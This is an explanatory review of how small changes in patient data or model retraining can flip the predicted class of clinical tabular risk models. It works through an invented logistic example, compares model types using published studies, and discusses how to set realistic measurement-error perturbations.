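# Decision boundary instability and the local robustness of predictions from clinical tabular models

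## Thresholds, decision boundaries and local robustness

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will have an outcome such as death within 30 days, from facts already in the patient's record. The model is tabular if those facts form a table with one row per patient and one column per variable, such as age, sex, a blood result or a diagnosis. Doctors often need a class (treat or do not treat, scan or send home) more than a probability. A threshold converts the probability into a class, so a small change in the data or the model can change the class of a patient whose estimated risk is close to the threshold.

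Local robustness is the degree to which a patient's predicted class stays the same when that patient's input values change slightly and the model is held fixed. It is a property of a single prediction, so the same model can be robust for most patients and fragile for others.

### From a row of data to a class

A small example makes the steps concrete. The model below and both of its patients are invented, and the coefficients carry no clinical authority. The model has three inputs: age in years, blood lactate (which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen) and blood creatinine (which rises when the kidneys clear waste poorly). It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

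log-odds = −6.0 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate (mmol/L) + 0.8 × creatinine (mg/dL)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so the sum can never run out of range. A second formula turns the sum back into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

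Patient A is 70 years old, with a lactate of 2.0 and a creatinine of 1.5. The log-odds are −6.0 + 2.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 = −1.0, which gives a risk of 0.269. Patient B differs only in having a creatinine of 2.0, which raises the log-odds to −0.6 and the risk to 0.354.

The decision threshold is the risk at or above which the model classifies a patient as positive, here "treat". In the example it is 0.25, or ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.099 in log-odds. Both patients' risks are above it, so the model assigns both to treatment.

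| | Age | Lactate | Creatinine | Log-odds | Risk | Margin (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.099 |
| Patient B | 70 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.499 |

The choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of only 0.02 for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, because a missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill. Other kinds of model calculate their scores differently, but the threshold is applied in the same way. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, can report the share of its trees that vote for the outcome, so 400 votes out of 500 give a risk of 0.80. A support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients by the widest possible gap, needs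 a separate regression to turn its output into a probability.

The decision boundary is the set of input values at which the score equals the threshold. For the invented model these are all the combinations that satisfy

0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate + 0.8 × creatinine = 4.901

The equation describes a flat plane in a space whose axes are age, lactate and creatinine, with "treat" on one side of the plane and "do not treat" on the other. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, can have a boundary that bends. The clinician normally sees only a risk and perhaps a recommendation.

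The margin is the distance between a patient's score and the threshold. Patient A's margin is 0.099 and patient B's is 0.499, about five times as large. Log-odds are a convenient unit because the inputs' contributions add up on that scale. An extra 0.5 mg/dL of creatinine adds 0.4 to any patient's log-odds, which is the difference between the two patients. The same increase in log-odds changes the predicted risk more for a patient whose risk is near 0.5 than for one whose risk is near 0 or 1.

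Margins of this kind are useful for comparing patients within one model, but not for comparing models. If a developer rescaled the scores so that each was twice as far from the threshold, every margin would double, but the boundary would not move and no prediction would be more robust. Some writers on machine learning therefore use "margin" for the distance to the boundary measured in the inputs themselves. A small margin alone does not show that a prediction lacks local robustness, which also depends on how far the patient's inputs can plausibly move.

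### Calibration

A predicted risk, such as 0.269, is useful only if it corresponds to how often the outcome occurs in patients. This agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies is called calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, explains that among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk of death, about 10% die. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* likewise relates one person's prediction to the observed frequency among all similar patients.

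Calibration compares predicted risks with outcomes across a group, so good calibration does not ensure that patient A's classification is stable. The invented model could be perfectly calibrated, with 26.9% of patients like A going on to have the outcome, and A's log-odds would still be 0.099 from the threshold. Conversely, if the model badly overstated risk, patient B might be on the wrong side of the threshold and stay there under every plausible change of input.

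Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, make the same separation. They define the robustness of a trained model's prediction by whether it changes when the inputs do, regardless of whether the original prediction was correct. Their example is an insurer that rejects an applicant and wants to show that slightly different details would have led to the same decision. A hospital could have a similar reason to check a treatment recommendation, particularly when nobody will learn for months whether it was right.

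### A moving patient and a moving boundary

Patient A's predicted class can change because A's data change, while the model's coefficients stay the same. For example, a second blood sample gives a slightly lower creatinine result, which puts A on the other side of the decision boundary.

The model's classification of A can also change while A's data stay the same. Retraining the model on last year's admissions changes the coefficients slightly, which can move the plane they define to the other side of A. Neural networks usually start training from random weights, so even two runs on identical data can produce different boundaries.

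A change in either the patient's data or the model can mean that a patient who qualified for treatment on Monday does not qualify on Friday. If the laboratory repeated the test and the hospital updated the software in the same week, the two predicted classes alone will not show which change was responsible. Running the new data through the old model and the old data through the new one can show this. Local robustness, as defined above, concerns only the change in the patient's data. Variation from retraining is called refit instability.

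Terminology in the literature is less consistent. *Stability Enhanced Large-Margin Classifier Selection* (Sun, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced "decision boundary instability" for the variation in a boundary caused by randomness in the training sample. The phrase could easily also describe a patient crossing a fixed boundary, so readers have to check which meaning is intended. "Perturbation" is ambiguous too, since Sun and colleagues use it for small changes to the training sample, whereas Scher and Trügler use it for changes to the input of a finished model.

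"Robustness" is looser still. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, went through 274 published records and sorted what their authors meant by the word into eight concepts:

- input perturbations and alterations
- missing data
- label noise, meaning errors in the outcomes used for training
- imbalanced data, where one class is rare
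- feature extraction and selection
- model specification and learning
- external data and domain shift, meaning use in other populations or settings
- adversarial attacks, meaning inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to change the prediction

Local robustness belongs mostly under input perturbations, the most common of the eight concepts. Input perturbations accounted for 142 of the 526 combinations of specialty, data, model and concept that the reviewers extracted (27%). Refit instability is closest to model specification and learning. A paper that calls its model "robust" may have tested something else, such as performance at a second hospital.

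The review provides limited evidence about tabular models for two reasons. Only 82 of the 526 combinations used clinical data, while 167 used images. The reviewers also searched mainly for "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and acknowledge that a term such as "stability" might have turned up different studies. Statisticians often use "stability" when they write about retraining, so the review is a poor guide to how much work exists on retraining.

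Even a measure based on input perturbations may describe a whole dataset rather than any particular patient. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, hold a trained network fixed and add random noise to its numeric inputs, in tables that include heart disease and breast cancer records. They then look for the smallest bound that the network's average error stays under with high probability (95% in their experiments). The bound is informative about the network, but it would not distinguish small shifts in everyone's score from large shifts in a few people's, since either could produce a moderate average error.

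### What accuracy and the area under the curve leave out

Standard performance figures can also miss changes in individual predictions. Accuracy is the share of patients whose predicted class matches their actual outcome, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a retrained model changes the predicted class of 60 patients out of 1,000, correcting 30 predictions and introducing 30 new errors. Accuracy stays the same, although 60 patients receive a different recommendation.

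The area under the ROC curve (AUC, also called the c-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold. Subtracting 0.2 from every patient's log-odds in the invented model leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but it moves Patient A from −1.0 to −1.2 and out of the treatment class.

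The two figures also don't measure how predictions respond to changes in a patient's data, because an ordinary test set contains only one recorded version of each patient's row. Two models could match on both figures even though one relies mostly on age, which barely varies from one record to the next, and the other on a blood test result that varies more.

There is good evidence that the problem is more than theoretical, at least for retraining. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, simulated patients whose true risks they knew and trained each of five model types 100 times, using a fresh sample of 500 patients each time. Average accuracy was similar across the five types, ranging from 72.4% to 73.8%. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the central 95% of the estimates spanned 0.26 under logistic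 regression and 0.49 under a neural network with two hidden layers. The network could give the same patient a risk of 0.2 or nearly 0.7, depending on the training sample. With 5,000 training patients, the ranges shrank to 0.08 and 0.15, still wide enough to straddle a threshold.

Individual risk estimates can also be unstable in models built from real patient records. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 752 patients, 53 of whom died, and then refitted it many times on resampled versions of the same data. The c-statistic stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79, but for patients with an original estimated risk of 0.4, the refitted models gave estimates from about 0.2 to 0.6. The dataset was small, but it met the minimum size for such a model under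 Riley and Collins's own published criteria.

The thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues shows how this can affect predicted classes. They fitted five kinds of model to the same 6,087 patients. Three of them (ordinary logistic regression, a penalised version called ridge regression, and a neural network) had the same AUC of 0.84 but classified patients very differently at the threshold of 0.02. Logistic regression caught 98% of the patients who had a clot and correctly cleared 31% of those who did not. The neural network caught 82% and cleared 75%. Ridge regression classified every patient as positive.

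This comparison is between modelling techniques, not refits of one model, and Yusufujiang and colleagues measured performance on the same data they used to build the models. Calibration probably also explains part of the gap. They describe the network as well calibrated across the range of risks, yet about 5% of the patients it placed below the threshold had a clot. If it were well calibrated at the low end, that figure should have been under 2%. A model can look well calibrated on a plot of the full range and still be wrong near the threshold.

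Two patients from the study show why the size of a change in estimated risk is a bad guide to whether the class changes. The threshold was 0.02. Patient 195 had an estimated risk of 0.011 under logistic regression, 0.012 under the neural network and 0.028 under ridge regression, so a difference of less than two percentage points changed the class. Patient 1142's estimates ranged from 0.03 under a random forest to 0.37 under the neural network, but the class stayed the same because they were all above the threshold.

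## Why a small change in a patient's data can change the predicted class

The two thrombosis patients got different predicted risks because different models scored them. When the model stays the same and a blood result changes, the change in predicted risk depends on how the model's score varies near the patient's values, which differs greatly between types of model.

### Logistic regression and a single tree

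In the invented logistic model, each input changes the log-odds at a constant rate, which is 0.8 per mg/dL for creatinine. If Patient A's creatinine falls from 1.50 to 1.45, the log-odds fall by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, from −1.00 to −1.04, and the risk falls from 0.269 to 0.261. Patient A still qualifies for treatment because the risk is above the 0.25 threshold.

Because the slopes are constant, the margin and the coefficients are enough to calculate what would flip the prediction. Dividing Patient A's margin of 0.099 by the creatinine coefficient of 0.8 gives 0.12, so creatinine would have to fall by a little over 0.12 mg/dL if nothing else changed. For Patient B the figure is 0.62 mg/dL.

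Developers of logistic models often replace the straight line for an input with a smooth curve (a spline), or let the slope of one input depend on the value of another. The slope then varies between patients, but the score still changes gradually. A yes-or-no input such as "creatinine at or above 1.5", however, makes the score jump when creatinine reaches 1.5, even if the rest of the model is smooth.

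The risk predicted by a decision tree changes only in such jumps. The tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs and gives all patients in the same final group (a leaf) the same risk. Suppose the smallest possible tree, with only one question (a split), gives a risk of 0.34 to patients with a creatinine of 1.50 or more and 0.18 to everyone else. The table compares this tree with the logistic model for a 70-year-old with a lactate of 2.0.

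| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Logistic risk | Logistic class | Tree risk | Tree class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.354 | treat | 0.34 | treat |
| 1.50 | 0.269 | treat | 0.34 | treat |
| 1.45 | 0.261 | treat | 0.18 | do not treat |
| 1.30 | 0.239 | do not treat | 0.18 | do not treat |

The fall from 1.50 to 1.45 flips A's prediction under the tree but not under the logistic model. A fall of 0.01 would have been enough to flip the tree's prediction. Away from the split, the tree does not respond to changes, so a patient can go from 2.00 to 1.50 with no change in predicted risk. Between 1.45 and 1.30, only the logistic model changes its classification, so neither model is more robust for all patients.

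The tree's margin can also be misleading. A risk of 0.34 is 0.435 above the threshold in log-odds, more than four times A's margin under the logistic model, yet the tree's prediction flips first. Whether a small change flips a tree's prediction depends on how far the patient's inputs are from a split that would change the class.

That split need not correspond to anything in the patient's physiology, since the training algorithm picks the value that best separates the outcomes in its data. Medical researchers have long searched for cut-points in a similar way. The review *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* found that published cut-points for measurements such as ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, often reflected little more than the middle of the sample. If the same is true of splits in a tree,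 they will tend to fall where there are the most patients, which leaves many people close to a jump in the model's output.

### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest averages the risks from many trees, so in a forest of 500, one tree can change the overall risk by at most 0.002. A small change in a patient's data can therefore change the overall risk substantially only if it changes the risks from many trees.

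Suppose all 500 trees have the same drop in risk as the invented tree, from 0.34 to 0.18, but different split points. If 50 of them split between 1.45 and 1.50, A's small fall in creatinine lowers the forest's risk by 50/500 × 0.16 = 0.016. If 400 do, the risk falls by 0.128. Forests use random resamples of the patients and random subsets of the inputs to build their trees, which usually spreads out the split points. But a strong jump in the training data can still make many trees split at the same value.

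In boosted tree models, such as the widely used XGBoost, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The model adds the trees' outputs instead of averaging them, so several small jumps in the same direction add up to a large one, while jumps in opposite directions cancel.

*Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) describes how random forests and boosted trees divide up the space of possible inputs. The split points of all the trees cut this space into boxes, and the score is constant inside each box. A patient's class can change only when the patient's data move into another box. For the same number and depth of trees, boosted trees produce fewer boxes than a random forest because they contain fewer distinct split rules. Having fewer boxes makes some calculations faster but does not guarantee more robust predictions, because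 a single large change in score between boxes can change the class even when several small changes would not.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between the layers. Its score usually has no jumps, but its slope can differ from one patient to another. Suppose a network gives Patient A the same log-odds as the logistic model, −1.0. If the network's slope for creatinine is 0.8 around that point, a fall of 0.05 lowers the log-odds by 0.04, as before. If the slope is 3, the same fall lowers the log-odds by 0.15 to −1.15, which is below the threshold of −1.099.

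The slope can also change as the patient's values change, which is called curvature. Suppose it is 0.8 at a creatinine of 1.50 mg/dL and steepens steadily to 1.3 at 1.40. The average slope over that interval is 1.05, so a fall of 0.10 mg/dL lowers the log-odds by 0.105, which is enough to change A's class. Someone who measured the slope only at A's recorded value would expect the log-odds to fall by 0.08 and would wrongly conclude that the class would stay the same.

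### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are also neural networks, but their developers train them in advance on many artificial tables. A hospital can then give the model a table of example patients with known outcomes, along with a new patient's row, and get a prediction without further training.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 49 classification datasets to study how three of these models get from the examples to a prediction. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote. At a late layer, it weights each example using a similarity measure learned in training, and a handful of examples receive most of the weight. The probabilities from a simple vote with these weights had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When the researchers made the weights equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to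 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

TabICLv2 behaves more like a rule that averages the model's internal representations of the examples in each class, then chooses the class whose average is closest to the new patient's representation. This rule was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. Biloš and colleagues present both rules as descriptions of the models' behavior, not of their internal computation.

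The rules suggest how a small change in a patient's data might change the predicted class. A slightly lower creatinine could shift TabPFNv2's weight from an example patient who died to one who survived. Because so few examples carry most of the weight, the score could then move sharply. Under TabICLv2, the patient would have to move closer to the average of the other class, which depends on many examples. This is a conjecture, since the experiments changed the examples but not the new patient's data.

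In those experiments, giving wrong labels to the most central examples lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), TabPFN's performance on synthetic data stayed high as the share of mislabelled examples grew, so it may matter which examples are mislabelled. Either way, a hospital that updates its example table could also change Patient A's class, much as retraining could, without changing A's data or the network's weights.

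Even a change with no clinical meaning, such as putting the creatinine column before the lactate column, can change the predicted class. Reordering columns changed accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on a dataset. Of the three models, Mitra ignores column order by design, and its predicted classes agreed at least 99.5% of the time after reordering. Biloš and colleagues removed the parameters that encode column position from the other two, which made them exactly insensitive to certain reorderings with essentially no loss of accuracy.

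Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, searched for changes to patients' data that would turn correct predictions into wrong ones. They used data on survival in intensive care, with 186 inputs. The changes had to stay within a distance limit and obey 31 rules about which combinations of values are possible. The table gives each model's recall, the percentage of patients in the positive class whom it classified correctly, before and after the search.

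| Model | Type | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | neural network | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| RLN | neural network | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| VIME | neural network | 72.3 | 50.3 |
| TabTransformer | neural network | 75.5 | 46.0 |
| TabNet | neural network | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | forest | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | foundation model | 70.7 | 30.8 |
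| TabICL | foundation model | 75.5 | 30.5 |

A model's type is a poor predictor of its robustness. The most robust model in the table, STG, and the least robust, TabNet, are both neural networks, and their recall differed by only about two points before the search. XGBoost and both foundation models lost more than half of their recall.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of everyday measurement error, because the search looked for the most damaging change within a generous limit, which is very different from a typical change. The comparison is also slightly uneven because one of the two search methods follows the slope of the score. Tree models have no usable slope, so only the other method could work on them.

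### How sharp changes get into a model

Flexible models can develop steep slopes and jumps by overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the training data as if they held generally. The risk is greatest where data are sparse, because one or two patients can determine the estimate for everyone like them.

*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* shows this with heat maps of predicted risk from three clinical datasets, covering ovarian tumours, traumatic brain injury and stroke. Each map plots risk over two continuous inputs, such as age and the tumour marker CA125. The risks from logistic regression changed smoothly, even though the model was allowed to fit curves. The random forest had "spikes of probability" around the training patients who had experienced the outcome. Where many of these patients were close together, the spikes merged into a broad area of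 high risk. An isolated patient could produce a peak that reflected only chance, and in the test data the outcomes in these sparse regions tended to occur in different places from the peaks.

A patient on the side of such a peak could lose much of their predicted risk through a small change in one input. Ordinary performance figures may not reveal this. In the ovarian data, the forest scored 0.97 on the training patients at telling five tumour types apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.20. On new patients it scored 0.56, still slightly better than the 0.52 of logistic regression. In the stroke data, the forest fell from 0.89 on the training patients to 0.35 on new ones, below the 0.41 of logistic regression.

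More training data would reduce chance peaks but would not remove a jump that is present in the recorded outcomes, and treatment rules can create such a jump. For example, if doctors start dialysis at a fixed creatinine value and dialysis saves lives, patients just above that value may die less often than patients just below it, even though their kidneys are working slightly worse. A model trained on these records will learn this drop in mortality.

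Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*) looked for traces of such rules in data from pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s and in three successive collections of intensive care records from a single hospital. They fitted additive models, which add together a separate risk curve for each input, and built the curves from boosted trees so that jumps could appear.

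In the pneumonia data, the risk of death rose suddenly as systolic blood pressure dropped below 80 mmHg. It also climbed rapidly as blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, increased from 30 to 40 mg/dL, and then levelled off.

In the most recent intensive care records, which cover 76,540 hospitalisations, the risk of death peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Simulations by Lengerich and colleagues suggest that the risk might form a peak because doctors follow a treatment threshold loosely. If they follow it strictly, the recorded risk jumps at the threshold.

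A fall in creatinine raises the predicted risk, instead of lowering it, when the patient is past the peak of a hump in the risk curve. A drop from 5.5 to 5.0 could therefore move such a patient into the positive class even though the kidney result had improved. Patient A's creatinine, at 1.5, is well below this range.

The risk curves and the treatment rates change at similar values, which suggests that treatment causes these patterns, but Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies. They also accept that sparse data may explain some of the apparent jumps, although they resampled the data to identify where the curves were uncertain.

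Some of the patterns faded as care changed. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the three intensive care datasets, and the steep rise in risk with urea nitrogen shrank. A model trained on old records could therefore contain a jump that current practice no longer produces.

Tree models can reproduce a jump in the records, while smoother methods such as splines and neural networks may miss it. The invented logistic model could only fit a straight line through the jump, so its predictions for patients near it would be steadier, but its risk estimates there would be less accurate.

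### Confident scores and deep trees

In some models, a small change in a patient's data can change the predicted class even when the score is far from the threshold. For a logistic regression with constant slopes, distance from the threshold is a roughly reliable sign that a prediction is safe, because a larger margin always requires a larger change along any given input.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows that a tiny input change can flip even a confident prediction. Its tool, VeriGB, translates a set of boosted trees into a logical formula, then tries either to prove that no input change within a set limit can flip a prediction or to find one that does. One model trained on handwritten digits classified an image as a 1 with 95% confidence. VeriGB found an almost indistinguishable version of the image, with no pixel changed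 by more than 3 levels on a scale of 256, that the model classified as a 7 with 90% confidence.

Confidence measures the height of the score at one point. It does not measure how close the nearest jumps in the score are, or how many of them move it in the same direction. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so tiny changes across the whole image can push values past splits in many trees at once. A clinical table with 20 columns offers fewer opportunities for this. The digit example shows that a confident prediction can be fragile, but not how often confident clinical predictions are. The intensive care results from Djilani and colleagues do not show this either, because recall counts a barely correct prediction the same as a confident one.

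Einziger and colleagues also noticed that models with deeper trees, which apply more tests in a row, tended to be less robust. They compared five digit-recognition models of nearly equal accuracy and counted the images for which VeriGB could prove that changing each pixel by at most 1 level would not alter the prediction.

| Tree depth | Number of trees | Accuracy | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
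| 4 | 100 | 95.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 65 | 95.7% | 52% |
| 7 | 40 | 95.8% | 52% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 95.8% | 27.5% |

The decline appears only at depth 10 and beyond, and the number of trees falls as depth rises, so the decline cannot be attributed to depth alone. Other results in the same paper show the opposite trend. Among models with exactly 20 trees, the proportion proved robust rose from 16.5% at depth 3 to 39.5% at depths 8 and 10. But accuracy also rose, from 87.9% to about 95%, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. The best support for the claim about depth comes from models of house prices, which had similar accuracy and between 50 and 500 trees. Among these, models with deeper trees or more trees made less robust predictions.

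Deeper trees are plausibly more fragile, because they place more splits around each patient and can end in leaves with very few patients. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, a more recent clinical paper, supports part of this explanation. It reports probability spikes in forests that could keep splitting until a leaf held only two patients. In its simulations, forests with at least 20 patients per leaf generally ranked new patients more accurately, which is evidence against the common advice to let trees grow fully when estimating risk.

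## Choosing which input changes to test

A drop of just over 0.12 mg/dL in Patient A's creatinine would flip the logistic model's prediction. Whether that matters depends on how often a second blood sample would come back that much lower even though A's illness had not changed. Before running any test, a tester therefore has to specify the possible changes to a patient's values and how likely each one is, which together make up the perturbation model.

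Scher and Trügler give each patient's row its own probability distribution of changes, because the size of an error can depend on the value. A temperature sensor may be noisier at high readings than at low ones, and a percentage cannot go above 100. The distribution can be a formula or a program that generates altered copies of the row. Defining it takes expert knowledge of where the values come from.

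### Laboratory values

Two blood results from the same stable patient differ partly because an analyser does not give exactly the same answer twice, even for one sample. This is analytical variation. The concentration in the blood also fluctuates around the person's usual level, which is within-person biological variation. Laboratories express both as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation (SD) as a percentage of the mean. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up, so the CVs combine as the root of the sum of squares:

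combined CV = √(analytical CV² + within-person CV²)

*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (2026), a study of laboratory quality control, uses 2.5% and 4.7% for creatinine, for a total of √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 5.3%. At Patient A's level of 1.5 mg/dL, that is an SD of 0.08 mg/dL. Even a perfect analyser would reduce the total only to 4.7%, because the larger source accounts for most of the variance.

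The analytical CV should come from the hospital's own laboratory. Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, recommend calculating it from about six months of routine measurements of control samples, so that it reflects changes of reagents, calibrators and staff. They also recommend using control samples with concentrations close to those at which clinicians make decisions. The figure excludes errors that arise before the analysis, such as transport delays, because they think laboratories cannot quantify them.

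If a patient's samples go to several laboratories, variation between laboratories also matters. *Assessing laboratory performance for markers of kidney injury/function* (2026) covers 4,927 laboratories, most of them in Brazil, and reports a median CV of about 3.4% for enzymatic creatinine tests. Using that figure instead of 2.5% raises A's SD only to 0.09 mg/dL.

The usual source for within-person variation is the online database of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM). EFLM's *Meta Analysis for Creatinine* lists several estimates of about 4.4% or 4.5%, some with intervals as wide as 2.3% to 5.7%. With an analytical CV of 2.5%, that interval would put A's SD between 0.05 and 0.09 mg/dL. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* cites within-person variation ranging from 0.5% for sodium to 135% for adrenaline, and notes that these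 are group averages, so one person's variation may be different.

The published figures also describe healthy people. Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020), in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*, pooled studies of healthy adults and estimated CVs of 4.5% for creatinine and 13.9% for urea. Studies of kidney transplant recipients and heart attack patients found more variation in creatinine, although it is unclear whether those patients were stable. The interval between samples can also matter. Two studies that sampled urea within a single day found CVs of only 4.8% and 7.5%. *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* adds that researchers collect such data under idealised conditions to avoid errors in taking and handling samples. The actual variation on a busy ward is probably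 larger. A hospital with repeated samples from its own stable patients can make its own estimate, for instance with the free web application that Çubukçu, Carobene and colleagues (2026) describe in *The BV calculator*.

There is much less evidence for lactate. Westgard's *Desirable Biological Variation Database specifications*, a 2014 list that the EFLM database has since replaced, gives a within-person CV of 27.2% from a single paper. *Lactate point-of-care testing for acidosis* reports analytical CVs of 5.5% and 1.1% for two bedside devices, measured at concentrations above 6 mmol/L. At Patient A's level of 2.0 mmol/L, the less precise device would contribute an SD of 0.11 mmol/L, and biological variation would contribute 0.54 mmol/L.

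In the invented example, errors are independent and normally distributed, with an SD of 0.08 mg/dL for creatinine and 0.2 mmol/L for lactate. Age is exact because the hospital calculates it from the date of birth. The creatinine SD follows from the published CVs. The lactate SD is an assumed value between the analytical error and the much larger biological variation in the 2014 list. Using that list's figure would give an SD of about 0.55 mmol/L. A constant CV would give Patient B, whose creatinine is 2.0 mg/dL, an SD of 0.11 mg/dL, but the example uses 0.08 for both patients to keep the arithmetic simple.

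These SDs describe how far one result typically is from the patient's usual level. Two results each have their own error, so the difference between them has an SD √2 times as large, or 0.11 mg/dL for A's creatinine. The quality control study includes this factor in its limit for a suspicious change in creatinine, which is 2.58 × √2 × 5.3%, or 19%. Natural variation should exceed that limit only 1% of the time. A tester who adds noise with an SD of 0.08 mg/dL to the recorded value is assuming that the value is A's usual level. The tester should use 0.11 mg/dL to estimate how far a second sample will differ from the first without assuming that the first was typical.

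### Which scale to use for the noise

Many tests use a more convenient scale than measurement error. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* (2026) varied every biomarker by the same ±5%, ±10% or ±20%. *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson's disease* used noise of 5% to 50% of each input's standard deviation across patients.

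Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, built a general procedure on the second of these scales. They worked in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo and tested the procedure on credit card data. For each row they generate many altered copies (100 in their experiments), run them through the model and take the root mean square of the changes in its prediction. The change to numeric column j is

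change = ε × b × σ_j

where σ_j is the column's SD across the dataset, ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and b is a "budget" that is the same for every numeric column. With a budget of 5%, a typical change is one-twentieth of the column's SD. An adaptive version replaces σ_j with a measure of how widely values are spread near the row in question, so that values in crowded regions change less than those in the sparse tails.

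The table shows how three scales would apply to the invented model in a hospital where the SDs across patients, also invented, are 16 years for age, 1.2 mg/dL for creatinine and 1.5 mmol/L for lactate.

| Size of a typical change | Age (years) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Lactate (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in the column's own units | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% of the population SD | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
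| One SD of measurement error | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The size of a change in raw units depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If the hospital switched to recording creatinine in µmol/L, a change of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.001 mg/dL. Scaling changes by the population SD avoids this problem, but the SD measures how much patients differ from each other. Using it would change A's age by more than a year and a half, even though A's date of birth is known. The SD also depends on which other patients are in the dataset. Adding patients from a dialysis unit, where creatinine is very high, would enlarge the changes to A's creatinine even though A's own blood test would be just as precise.

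Substances also rank differently on the two kinds of spread. In Westgard's list, creatinine varies by 14.7% between people and 5.95% within a person, whereas lactate varies by 16.7% between people and 27.2% within a person. Noise set at 10% of the between-person variation would be about a quarter of the within-person variation for creatinine but only a sixteenth for lactate, so a model that relied heavily on lactate would look far more robust than it was.

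A clinician wants to know whether another equally good measurement of the same patient would have led to a different recommendation. Only the SD of the measurement error, including biological fluctuation, is a suitable scale for testing this. When no error estimates exist, the population SD is a reasonable fallback for comparing models on one dataset, and Prakash and colleagues recommend their measure more for comparing models than for judging a single one.

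In their tests, the choice of scale affected the average change in prediction more than the choice of model did. At a 5% budget, with numeric columns only, switching to the adaptive scale reduced the average change by about 70% for all three models. On the original scale, the most stable model's average change was about a fifth smaller than the least stable model's. The ranking of the models was the same on both scales, but an average change reported without its scale would mean little.

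### Instruments, units and rounding

Random noise raises some patients' values and lowers others', but a new instrument can shift everyone's in the same direction. In the comparison of bedside lactate devices, one read 5.3% lower than the reference analyser and the other 1.6% higher. A lactate of 2.0 mmol/L would become 1.89 on one and 2.03 on the other. A tester should apply such a shift to all patients at once, because independent noise would hide its effect on how many patients the model classifies as positive.

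Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, distinguish two kinds of traceability that help in choosing which input changes to test. Metrological traceability links a result to a reference standard through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with its own uncertainty. Algorithmic traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a model got from the source data to its output, including the code version, unit conversions and handling of missing values. Neither guarantees the other, since a model may convert fully traceable blood results in a way that nobody can audit, and two analysers may disagree even when the software records are perfect. Li and Plebani warn that a model trained on results from one platform may perform worse on another, even if both use the same names for the substance and unit.

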